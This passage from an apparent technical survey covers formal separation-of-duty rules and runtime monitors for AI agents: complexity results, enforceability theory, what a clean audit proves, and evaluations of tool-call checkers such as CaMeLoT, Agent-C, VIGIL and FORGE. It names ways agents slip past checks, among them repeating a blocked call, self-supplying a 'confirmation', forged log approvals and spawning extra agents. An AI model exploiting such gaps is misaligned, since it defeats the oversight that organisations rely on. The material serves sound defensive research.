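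### How much computation the checks need

Li and Wang proved that deciding whether a set of people satisfies a term is *NP-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known method is fast on every case. Here, a solution assigns people to places in the term. Given an assignment, a program can quickly confirm that everyone has the right role and that no one is on both sides of a ⊗. Without one, the program may have to try a very large number of assignments.

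Many practical terms are much easier to check. If a term only joins single-person requirements with ⊗, checking it means matching people to places, which standard algorithms do quickly. Li and Wang identify a wider class of terms, including some that use all six operators, that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. The rule about the manager other than Bob is not in that class as written, because it has ⊙ inside ⊗. But for sets of people it is equivalent to a rule that is in the class, which requires the manager to work either with one person who is both an accountant and a clerk or with a separate accountant and clerk.

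Checking permissions in advance is also hard in general. Li and colleagues consider the static rule that no *k* − 1 users may together hold all the permissions for a task, so at least *k* users must cooperate to have them all. In their example, buying goods takes four permissions, and the firm wants to require at least three people. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. No one has all four permissions, but Alice and Bob together do, so two people are enough and the rule fails.

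They proved that checking such rules is *coNP-complete*. A "no" can be confirmed quickly from a counterexample, such as Alice and Bob, but a "yes" requires ruling out every counterexample, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. The difficulty depends mainly on *k*. A program can check a two-person rule by looking at each principal's permissions separately, so this common rule is quick to check even in a large organisation. For a three-person rule, it can look at every pair of principals, which for 10,000 principals is about 50 million pairs. For a four-person rule, the same organisation has about 167 billion groups of three.

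Organisations often avoid the problem by forbidding people to hold certain pairs of roles. A program can check these prohibitions quickly, but someone must also verify that they are sufficient. No such prohibition helps if a single role contains all four permissions. Li and colleagues proved that verifying sufficiency is also coNP-complete, even when the prohibitions cover only pairs of roles and the aim is only to prevent any one person from doing the whole task.

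*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asks a similar question about current coding agents. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, it finds the smallest group of principals that can cause that outcome. The minimum is taken over all the states that a configuration allows, including those in which agents have started other agents. In Codex's two approval modes, 597 of the outcomes are possible, and 279 of these require both the assistant and a reviewer. The reviewer is the user in one mode and another AI model in the other. In Full Access mode, the assistant can cause all 599 alone. A two-person rule for those 279 outcomes would therefore fail in Full Access and hold in both approval modes, if an AI reviewer counts as a second party.

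Basin and colleagues measured how much monitoring during a run slowed the workflow in the hospital case. They connected their monitor to a commercial workflow system and averaged ten runs of a process with seven tasks performed by people. The system called the monitor twice per task, once to check who was eligible and once to record who took the task. Communication took 150 to 200 milliseconds per call. Recording who took the task needed about 24 milliseconds of computation, while the computation time for checking eligibility grew with each completed task. They put the overall slowdown at under 10%.

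This figure depends on how slow the rest of the system was. The workflow software itself took 2 to 15 seconds to make the next task available and another 1 to 3 seconds when someone claimed it. The same two calls would take up a much larger share of an agent's time if it made several tool calls per second. However, a company could restrict the monitor to sensitive calls and run it on the same machine.

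The exponential growth could be a bigger problem. In the worst case, the monitor's running time doubles with each additional participant, because the number of ways to divide the participants into two groups doubles. Twelve participants can be divided in 4,096 ways, and 40 in about a trillion. Basin and colleagues considered this acceptable because the business processes they had seen contained about a dozen human tasks on average. A run in which agents start dozens of other agents could take much longer to check, at least if the term contains a + and many of those agents perform tasks that the monitor has to count.

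### When nobody may take the next step

A rule can also be so strict that no one can finish the task. Suppose a payment has three steps (request, approve and release), and a different principal must perform each one. Only agent-17 and agent-22 are available, and both have permission for all three steps. Agent-17 requests the payment and agent-22 approves it. Now neither may release it. The log contains no violation, but the payment is stuck. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes such a situation as amounting to a denial of service.

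No other assignment would have worked, since three steps that all require different principals need at least three principals. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, define the general *workflow satisfiability problem* as deciding whether people can be assigned to steps without breaking any constraint, given the steps, the people who may perform each one and the constraints between steps. They proved that this is NP-complete even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different people. Their proof uses graph colouring, in which connected points of a network must have different colours. Steps correspond to points, conflicts to connections and people to colours, so the stuck payment corresponds to a triangle with only two colours available.

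Adding a third principal may not be enough. Suppose agent-31 joins but may only request payments. In the two valid assignments, agent-31 makes the request, and either agent-17 approves the payment and agent-22 releases it, or the reverse. If agent-17 makes the request instead, agent-22 can approve the payment, but then no agent can release it. A monitor that only compares each action with earlier ones would allow agent-17's request, because it conflicts with no earlier action. To prevent the deadlock, the monitor has to check before each step that the remaining steps would still have a valid assignment.

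This is feasible if the task has few steps. Wang and Li give a method for "different person" constraints whose running time is at most proportional to *k*^(*k*+1) × *n*, where *k* is the number of steps and *n* is the size of the whole input. A step with at least *k* eligible principals can be assigned last, because the other steps can use up at most *k* − 1 of them. The program only has to try combinations for steps with fewer eligible principals. For three steps, the factor is 81, however many principals there are. For twelve steps, it is about 10¹⁴, so this method is impractical for long tasks, though researchers have since found faster ones.

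Absences make the problem harder. In the example, if a fourth principal had permission for every step, the payment could still go through with any one of the four unavailable. Wang and Li showed that when people can drop out during a task, checking for this kind of resilience is PSPACE-complete in general, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Agents can also become unavailable, for example when a credential expires or a program stops them.

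An agent system can satisfy a rule that compares only the names of principals by starting a new agent with whatever permissions the next step requires. A stricter rule could require the steps to have different controlling parties, so that a company controlling all the agents could not finish a payment by starting more of them. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) studies constraints of this type, in which people belong to groups and only the differences between groups matter. It proves that deciding whether a workflow can be completed under such constraints remains manageable when there are few steps, and it provides an algorithm that is useful in practice, including for monitors that run alongside the workflow.

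All these methods require a list of the remaining steps. A workflow designer can supply one, but an agent that chooses its steps as it goes has no such list at the start. A monitor could still plan for the steps that the payment system requires, such as approval and release, and ignore whatever the agent does in between.

### Loops and unfinished runs

Basin and colleagues state two limits that matter more for agents than for hospital staff. One is that the algebra handles loops poorly. Suppose agents revise a payment request until someone approves it. A sensible rule would bar the agent that prepared the request in one round from reviewing it in the same round, but let agents swap jobs between rounds. No term can express this rule for an unlimited number of rounds, because each ⊗ in a term separates duties once and + can only repeat a requirement about a single person. Li and Wang restricted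 + in this way because, if it could repeat a requirement about a group, it would be unclear whether the repeated groups could share members.

Basin and colleagues suggest dividing a process with loops by hand into smaller processes without loops. This works if the designer knows where each round starts, which is often unclear when an agent decides for itself to try again. Formulas that begin with ALWAYS avoid this problem because they apply to every approval.

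The theorem is also limited to runs that finish. Before the end, even a good run usually doesn't satisfy its term, because some of the required people have not acted yet. The monitor may also accept the beginning of a run that cannot be completed, as with agent-17's request above. Basin and colleagues left preventing this to future work, and their prototype did not handle aborted or suspended tasks.

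For a fixed workflow this is often acceptable, because the designer can put the irreversible step last. But terms do not constrain the order of tasks, and an agent may not follow the designer's order. Suppose the rule is Requester ⊗ Approver+, and the payment service has the approver role so that its release can count. Agent-17 requests the payment, the service releases the money, and the run crashes before anyone else approves it. The theorem does not cover this payment because the run never finished. For irreversible actions, it is safer to attach the condition to the action itself, as the two-approver formula does by requiring both approvals before the release.

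## What can a monitor enforce, and what does a clean result prove?

A monitor can check the two-approver formula before the release because the formula depends only on earlier events. Rules that depend on future events, such as a rule that a second reviewer must eventually respond, are much harder to monitor. Computer scientists call the two-approver rule a *safety* property and the eventual-response rule a *liveness* property.

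### Safety and liveness

Both are *trace properties*, conditions that each single trace either meets or breaks, without comparison to other traces. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define them for traces that may be finite or infinite:

- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning σ such that every trace starting with σ also violates P.
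- P is a liveness property if every finite trace is the beginning of some trace that satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property appears at a definite point in the log, and no later event can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied by later events, no matter how much of the log has already been recorded.

Bauereiss and Hutter (2014), in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control for Workflow Management Systems*, define separation of duty as a safety property. In their example, a company's hiring process includes two medical examinations. Different medical officers must carry them out, so that no single officer can reject an unwanted candidate for invented medical reasons. For two activities *a* and *a*′, a trace complies if, for all users *u* and *u*′,

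*u* performs an event of *a* ∧ *u*′ performs an event of *a*′ → *u* ≠ *u*′.

This rule is a safety property. A trace that breaks it contains an event of *a* and an event of *a*′ by the same person. The part of the trace up to and including the later event already breaks the rule, and so does every continuation of that part, because it still contains both events.

The three payment rules are safety properties for a similar reason. Each formula starts with ALWAYS and refers only to the current event and earlier ones, so if it fails at event 4, no later event can change that.

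"A second reviewer eventually responds" is not a safety property. No finite log can prove a violation, because the response could always be the next event. Adding a deadline, as in "a second reviewer responds within two days", makes the rule a safety property, because once two days pass without a response, no later event can undo the violation.

An unfinished run may fail a term that describes a team and still go on to satisfy it. A rule requiring runs to satisfy such a term becomes a safety property if it restricts only the end marker ✓, allowing it only when the events before it satisfy the term.

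### Monitors that can only stop a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees only one run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. It can't see the future, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the grounds that later steps might repair it. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these three requirements define a safety property.

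Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing that service, but the seller can still do nothing, leaving the customer without the service. Guaranteed service after payment is not a safety property, so no monitor of this type can enforce it. Similarly, a monitor can hold up agent-17's payment until two others have approved it, but it can't make anyone approve.

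Instead of stopping a whole run when one step is wrong, a monitor can refuse that tool call and let the agent propose another. According to Schneider, adding this option doesn't change which policies monitors can enforce. If an organisation runs a separate monitor for each of the three payment rules, the monitors together enforce all three.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to have *soundness* (whatever it lets through obeys the policy) and *transparency* (it leaves compliant runs unchanged). The theorem about team rules guarantees much the same two properties.

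### Monitors that hold actions back

Some monitors can do more than stop a program or refuse its actions. Ligatti and colleagues study *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can hold actions back while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence complies.

Consider the rule that any run that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run that has not yet performed an audit can still become valid by performing one later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back every action until the audit. If the audit never comes, no actions are released, which also complies because a run with no actions needs no audit.

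Edit automata can provably enforce *renewal properties*, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. On a compliant infinite run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

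It doesn't contain the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, if there are at least two resources. The program may always open the next resource before it closes the last one, so they are never all closed at once. The same problem arises in an accounts department that always has some request waiting for review. But if the order of the payments doesn't matter, a monitor could hold each payment until its own review arrives.

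Holding actions back also has practical limits. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. It may also lack the secret keys needed to insert an action. Even with agent-31's credential, a monitor could not usefully supply a missing second approval, because the approval would reflect the monitor's decision rather than that of agent-31's controlling party.

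*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to a gate that decides on each of an agent's tool calls before the call has an irreversible effect. Such a gate can enforce a safety policy if its memory can track which histories comply, but it can enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. Ray illustrates the difference with the policy "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, it can't take it back, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

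The simplest solution is to reverse the order and require confirmation before payment. This rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. Reversing the order works for approvals, which can come first, but not for a receipt that only exists once the money has arrived.

Holding back changes is more practical when an agent is working on files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system and commits the changes only if the policy permits them.

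### Actions that a monitor can see but not block

There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce, because the violation may come from an action it can't prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes *controllable* actions, which a monitor can block, from *only observable* actions, which it can see but not block. Clock ticks are only observable, and for most monitors, an administrator's decision to give someone a role is too.

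A monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, a policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until enough time has passed. A policy that requires a delivery within three time units of each request is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it. The policy is violated when the deadline passes without a delivery, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

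Their theorem states exactly when a monitor can enforce a policy. There are three conditions:

- Every violation becomes final at an action that the monitor can block.
- A program can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one.
- Doing nothing complies.

For policies that a finite-state machine can describe, a program can check these conditions before anyone deploys the monitor, although this problem is PSPACE-complete.

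An agent's tool call is controllable if it has to pass through the monitor before it takes effect, but an outside party's action usually isn't controllable. Suppose approvers use a bank's website, and the company's monitor receives a record of each approval only afterwards. The monitor can't enforce rule (a), no self-approval, because the forbidden act is the approval itself. It can still enforce rule (b), two approvers, as long as the company's own payment service makes the release. A self-approval on the bank's website doesn't count towards the two approvals required for the release.

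Rule (c), current approvals, also remains enforceable if a supplier can change its account number without going through the monitor. The monitor detects the change and blocks the release until everyone who approved the old content has approved the new content. But if the bank could release the money itself, the company's monitor could only report violations of the three rules. It is therefore best to attach a rule's condition to an action that the monitor controls.

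Later work makes finer distinctions. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, classify actions by how much control the monitor has over them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels events as observable, suppressable or causable. The monitor can order the system to perform a causable event. For example, a reminder to the second reviewer could be causable, though the reviewer's answer is only observable.

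### When enforcement reveals a secret

Blocking can also affect confidentiality. In Bauereiss and Hutter's hiring process, the human resources department must not learn the contents of the medical reports. Denying the department access to the files isn't enough, because staff might work out the contents from how the process behaves. The model therefore requires that, if a run contains a confidential event, there is another possible run without that event that looks the same to human resources. A similar condition prevents staff from inferring that a confidential event did not happen.

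These conditions are *hyperproperties* because they concern the whole set of possible runs. A monitor that enforces separation of duty removes runs from this set, and a secret may have stayed hidden only because one of those runs was possible.

Suppose a company has only two medical officers and keeps confidential which of them worked on the first examination. If both did, neither may carry out the second, and the process gets stuck. Anyone who notices the delay can infer that both officers worked on the first examination. Bauereiss and Hutter describe such a deadlock, in which confidential events by different users rule out every possible assignment.

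They also prove that separation of duty is compatible with their confidentiality requirements if the assignment of users to activities is not confidential, if the users' actions in the two activities are all confidential or all visible, or if the system already separated the duties before anyone added the rule. Their hiring process meets the first condition because only the medical details are secret, not the officers' names. A company that wants to hide who reviews a payment would have to check compatibility more carefully, since a refusal can reveal who has already acted.

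### Checking before, during and after a run

An organisation can check a plan before the agent starts, block actions during the run, or audit the log afterwards. These methods support different claims:

| Method | Claim about this run | Claim about future runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a plan beforehand | It will comply if the agent follows the plan | None, unless they follow the same plan |
| Blocking during the run | It complies in every action that the monitor controls | The same, while the monitor stays in place |
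| Auditing afterwards | The log contains a violation, or it doesn't | None |

Checking before a run is much more powerful for ordinary programs than for agents. Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone can prove that it never violates the policy. The proof covers every possible run, because the program's text determines what it can do. An agent's plan doesn't determine its actions, because the agent may choose a step that isn't in the plan, for example when a tool returns an error.

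One could instead use *model checking*, which checks everything the agent's permissions would allow. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model checking can handle richer temporal conditions than monitors can, but that realistic tasks have too many possible states to check.

A monitor that blocks actions during the run can guarantee compliance without predicting what the agent will do. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove this in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* for agents that test websites for weaknesses. Their monitor allows an action only if it complies with a contract, given the actions so far. The proof is by induction. A run with no actions complies. If a run complies so far and the monitor refuses the next action, the run stays the same. If the monitor allows the action, the action complies, so the longer run does too.

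The proof relies on no assumptions about the AI model, so it holds even if someone has tricked the model or trained it to misbehave. It does require that every relevant action reach the monitor, with a correct description, before taking effect.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that the runtime monitors it reviews give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. This is compatible with the induction, which covers runs of any length but only the conditions in the contract, so every action can comply and the task can still go badly.

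Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so an organisation can't predict a monitor's effect from runs without one. Ray ran 389 test tasks both with and without a gate that used a small AI model to judge each call. The gate helped overall. In 34 tasks, an attack on the agent succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 others the agent avoided the attack without the gate and fell for it when the gate intervened. In a larger experiment, the same gate intervened on 78% of calls, and the agent completed fewer of its tasks. A gate that only compares recorded names would not make this model's mistakes, but its refusals could still lead the agent to try a different action.

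An audit can't prevent a violation, and the 48,000 euros may be gone by the time it finds one. But it can use information that arrives late, such as the discovery that one employee controlled both approvers. It can also cover actions that the monitor could see but not block. For a safety property, the log up to the violation is enough to show what went wrong. A thousand clean audits are some evidence about how an agent usually behaves, but they don't rule out a violation in the next run, particularly if the agent's model or tools change.

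### What a clean result proves

A clean result is a monitor's finding that the log contains no violation. This finding is only about the log, so concluding that two parties really approved a payment also requires connecting the log to what happened. The derivation below makes that connection explicit. It is not taken from the literature, although several papers make similar assumptions.

Rule (b) compares principals, but the conclusion should be about the people or organisations behind them. Suppose that a register lists the controlling party of each principal, and write party(*p*) for the party it gives for *p*. The two-approver rule then becomes:

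ALWAYS ∀*c*: release(*c*) → ∃*p*, *q*: party(*p*) ≠ party(*q*) ∧ ONCE approve(*p*, *c*) ∧ ONCE approve(*q*, *c*)

(The argument doesn't need the conditions about the requester, so the formula leaves them out.)

**Guarantee.** If the log satisfies this rule and money left the company in case *c*, then at least two controlling parties acted on *c*, by approving it, before the money left. This holds under four assumptions:

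1. Every route to the payment produces a release event, no later than the moment the money leaves.
2. The log is complete, correct and in order. It contains every event that occurred and no others, with the right principal and action.
3. Each event in the log has the case that it really concerned.
4. The register gives each principal's true controlling party at the time of each event.

**Proof.** Money left the company in case *c*, so a release event occurred by then (assumption 1). The log contains this event (assumption 2) and lists it under *c* (assumption 3). Because the log satisfies the rule, it also contains earlier approvals of *c* by some *p* and *q* with party(*p*) ≠ party(*q*). These approvals really occurred, and they came before the release (assumption 2). They really concerned *c* (assumption 3). And *p* and *q* really carried out the decisions of two different parties (assumption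 4). ∎

The guarantee says nothing about a case without a payment. An empty log satisfies the rule, because there is no release to check.

All four assumptions are necessary. In each example below, one fails and the other three hold, and the log passes even though fewer than two parties have approved the payment of invoice 4412.

| Failed assumption | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| 1. Routes | Agent-17 pays through the bank's website without any approval, and no release event occurs. |
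| 2. Log | Only agent-22 approves, and agent-17 adds a false approval by agent-31 to the log. |
| 3. Cases | Only agent-22 approves invoice 4412, but the log also lists agent-31's approval of invoice 4413 under 4412. |
| 4. Parties | The register gives agent-22 and agent-31 different owners, but one employee directs both. |

Some missing log entries are much more dangerous than others. If the log loses an approval, the checker raises a false alarm, which is annoying but safe. If the log loses a release, the checker has nothing to test, so the payment passes unchecked. Rules (a) and (c) also depend on the absence of certain events, so a lost request can hide a self-approval, and a lost edit can hide an outdated approval.

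Errors in the register also have unequal consequences. Listing one party as two hides violations, whereas merging two parties into one entry only causes false alarms. The checker should therefore not count an agent as a separate party unless it is clear who controls that agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) similarly assumes that the system can trace every alias to an authoritative identity, and that it refuses the action if the identity is ambiguous.

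The first assumption has the longest history. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise says that a checkpoint covers all of an AI agent's actions only if the agent cannot act without going through it.

The closest published result is in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers agents that verify bank customers' identities. It proves that an audit of one customer's case returns "complete" exactly when the case meets five conditions, such as using only approved policies. The proof assumes, among other things, that every tool call goes through a checkpoint, that the log has all the necessary fields, that nobody can rewrite the log, and that the recorded roles are correct. The paper treats an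 event labeled with the wrong case as a way of bypassing the checkpoint. It seems better to assume separately that every event has the right case, because a call can go through every checkpoint and still carry the wrong invoice number.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee is only that two different parties acted. It doesn't show that the second party judged the invoice well, or that the two did not collude. An approval can produce exactly the same event whether the approver spent an hour checking the invoice carefully or only glanced at the total. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* similarly acknowledges that a complete record can still contain a wrong decision about a customer.

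## How do current systems check agents' action sequences, and how well?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many systems that check an agent's tool calls against formal rules. Some examine the agent's plan before it runs, some intervene while the model is writing a tool call, and most inspect each call after it is written but before it takes effect. In tests, they stop nearly all violations of the rules they enforce. But most of those rules concern the order of calls, and none of the tested rules described below requires a requester and an approver to be different principals.

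### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It uses two models. The first receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker that examines the program before any tool runs.

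CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the program. It labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier, and whether any arguments come from untrusted sources. A model checker then tests the machine against rules in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that covers all the paths a program could take. AG φ means φ holds at every point on every path, and AF φ means every path eventually reaches a point where φ holds. If a rule fails, the model checker produces a path that breaks it, and the planning model uses this path to repair the plan.

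One test scenario is an agent that investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer (a host) from the network. The rule that Nikolaou and colleagues describe as human approval before strong action is:

AG((call_isolate_host ∨ call_block_ip ∨ call_disable_account) ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)

In words, before the plan isolates a host, blocks an internet address or disables an account, it must have called a tool that requests approval from the incident response team. The rule doesn't require anyone to grant the approval. In their example of a safe plan, the agent requests approval and isolates the host in the next line, without looking at the reply. The rule also doesn't say who must approve or which host the approval covers. (A version in their introduction does name the host, but the tested rule leaves it out.)

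Another rule for the same agent is AF(call_isolate_host), which requires every path to isolate the host eventually. It is meant to catch attacks that talk the agent out of acting. But a plan that isolates the host only if the team approves fails this rule, because the host is never isolated on the path where the team refuses. A plan can satisfy both rules only by isolating the host whatever the team replies, unless the approval tool itself stops the plan after a refusal.

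A stricter formula would not solve this at the planning stage. CaMeLoT leaves out the conditions of "if" statements and treats both branches as possible. The model checker therefore cannot distinguish a plan that isolates the host if the team approves from one that isolates it if the team refuses.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one unsafe plan by hand for each of seven rules. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. CaMeLoT also rejected four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when asked, for example, to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT and CaMeL agreed on whether to allow 59 of 75 plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The seven-plan test is small, and the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to check. Still, because CaMeLoT has the whole plan in advance, it can check that every ticket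 the plan opens will eventually be resolved or escalated, which a monitor can't do.

### Correcting the model while it writes a call

Most agents have no complete plan to check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is still writing it. Agent-C uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, to check whether the partial call would break a rule given the earlier calls. If so, Agent-C makes the model rewrite it. With an open-weight model it can replace a single argument, but with a closed model it has to request a whole new call. It repeats this until a call complies or it runs out of attempts.

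One of Agent-C's rules is for a shop's customer service agent. Before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email address, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C queries the shop's records to identify the owner, so it can check the rule even if the owner's name isn't in the log.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With it, both followed them 100% of the time, as expected, because Agent-C checks every call against the same rules as the test. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This result is more informative because blocking calls could easily have lowered these rates.

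### Checking each call before it takes effect

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. A skill's documentation often contains rules that no software enforces. VIGIL uses a language model to translate these rules into a small formal language. An SMT solver then decides, without the model, whether the agent's next call breaks them.

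In their main example, a driving system estimates how its camera has moved, and another skill must not use the estimate until something has validated it. VIGIL's form prec(ψ, ψ′) allows an event of type ψ only after one of type ψ′, and a shared variable *x* ties the two events to the same value. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

prec(use ∧ transform = *x*, validate ∧ target = *x*)

Without *x*, validating any file would satisfy the rule. In the reported run, the agent validated the final output but not the estimate it was based on, so each call looked correct on its own.

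They tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which they had labelled 72 as violations and 80 as harmless:

| Checker | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permissions for each call) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec (rules triggered by a proposed call) | 34 | 12 |

These figures are more informative than a score of 100% because people labelled the violations separately from the formal rules. In one violation that VIGIL missed, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the log. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change that moved a single appointment.

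The AI judge's weaker result is consistent with Nguyen's *VerAct*, which found that using language models to verify actions reduced performance by 41%. A symbolic checker allowed no violations in 28,080 test episodes and had a success rate of 80.1%.

AgentLTL, a system by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, uses the same temporal rules to score finished logs and to block calls during a run. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

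*C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

In one evaluation, seven models attempted artificial tasks that require up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools in the right order. Without blocking, average scores ranged from 0.596 to 0.909. Blocking a bad call and explaining why raised the score for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.789 to 0.961. However, an agent in this mode can get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments. A stricter mode, which ends the run after three violations of the same rule, produced the lowest score for four models because they had no chance to recover.

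Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward in training. A small model's average compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. A partial score is useful for training but misleading for separation of duty, because a payment log that satisfies 19 of 20 equally weighted rules scores 0.95 even if the broken rule is the ban on self-approval. The mode that lets repeated calls through would also be unsuitable, since an agent could approve its own payment by making the same call twice.

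### Where a consent event comes from

An agent's log contains text as well as actions, so a checker has to decide which text counts as an event. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that has to make this decision when checking four rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. C-Trace labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves, then forwards the event, blocks it or removes some of the data.

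The consent rule is:

∀*i*, *c* ∈ C(*e*ᵢ), π ∈ Π(*e*ᵢ): processes(*e*ᵢ, *c*) ∧ π ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃*j* < *i*: *e*ⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤)

Here C(*e*ᵢ) is the set of data categories in event *i*, Π(*e*ᵢ) is its set of purposes, and LegInt contains the purposes that don't need consent. Under this rule, if an event uses personal data for a purpose that needs consent, an earlier event must record consent for that purpose. The dot is a wildcard, so the rule does not compare the person who consented with anyone else.

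If a user writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", an agent may accept this claim and try to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a Consent event. Otherwise, anyone who could write to the agent could create consent by claiming it.

Likewise, an approve event should come only from the approval system, after the approver has logged in there. If an invoice contains the words "approved by the finance director", or agent-17 reports that agent-22 has agreed, the log should record a message, not an approval. This removes one way of getting a false approval into the log, but it doesn't help if the requester can use the approver's credentials.

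C-Trace treats requests to delete data differently. A clear request from the user is enough to create an Erasure event, which stops the agent from disclosing that person's data. This seems reasonable because a false erasure can only restrict the agent, while a false consent gives it more freedom. A payment system could similarly accept an informal message that withdraws an approval but not one that grants one.

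Kahani and colleagues wrote the rules in Python, for use during a run, and also as temporal formulas for MonPoly, the log checker mentioned earlier. The two versions found the same violations at the same points in all 400 traces, 320 from attacks and 80 from ordinary use. This is good evidence that the Python program implements the formulas correctly, but not that the labels are right, because both versions read the same labelled events.

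They then measured how much labelling errors matter. The tests covered agents for shopping, air travel, healthcare and banking, with 400 attack dialogues for each:

| Labels for data categories | Highest attack success rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% |
| 10% error rate | 12% | 16% |
| 50% error rate | 60% | 54% |

The attack figures come from randomly removing labels and the false-positive figures from adding wrong ones. Attacks that used data for an undeclared purpose never succeeded, even at the highest error rate, because the rule against them relies on the purpose label, which the experiment left intact, and not on the data categories. For separation of duty, this suggests taking the principal and the case from the payment system's fields instead of having a program guess them from text.

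Whether an attack succeeded is partly a matter of interpretation. Kahani and colleagues gave another AI model the text of the law and had it judge the violations independently. Its judgments matched those of their test program in at least 99% of the cases about erasure and unnecessary data, but in only 71% of those about consent.

### Rules that use authenticated identities

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which comes closer to what separation of duty needs. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. FORGE records which entity produced each event and which earlier events may have influenced it. It also itself verifies the identity behind each action, using a certificate, login token or API key, so an agent can't just claim to be someone else.

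One test used a team of agents that look for side effects of medicines. Under the test's rule, an agent may query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels only if it has received a confirmation in the same session and is working for a user with the right role. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE, they made none. The final answers were correct in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE.

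Palumbo and colleagues describe the confirmation as supervisor approval, but the rule checks only that the register_fda_usage tool returned a confirmation. After FORGE blocked a query, the agent called this tool itself and tried again. The rule is stronger than CaMeLoT's because it requires a positive reply, and it prevents one session from using another's approval, but it doesn't check who gave the approval.

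On AgentDojo, enforcing one FORGE policy reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### When the facts are uncertain

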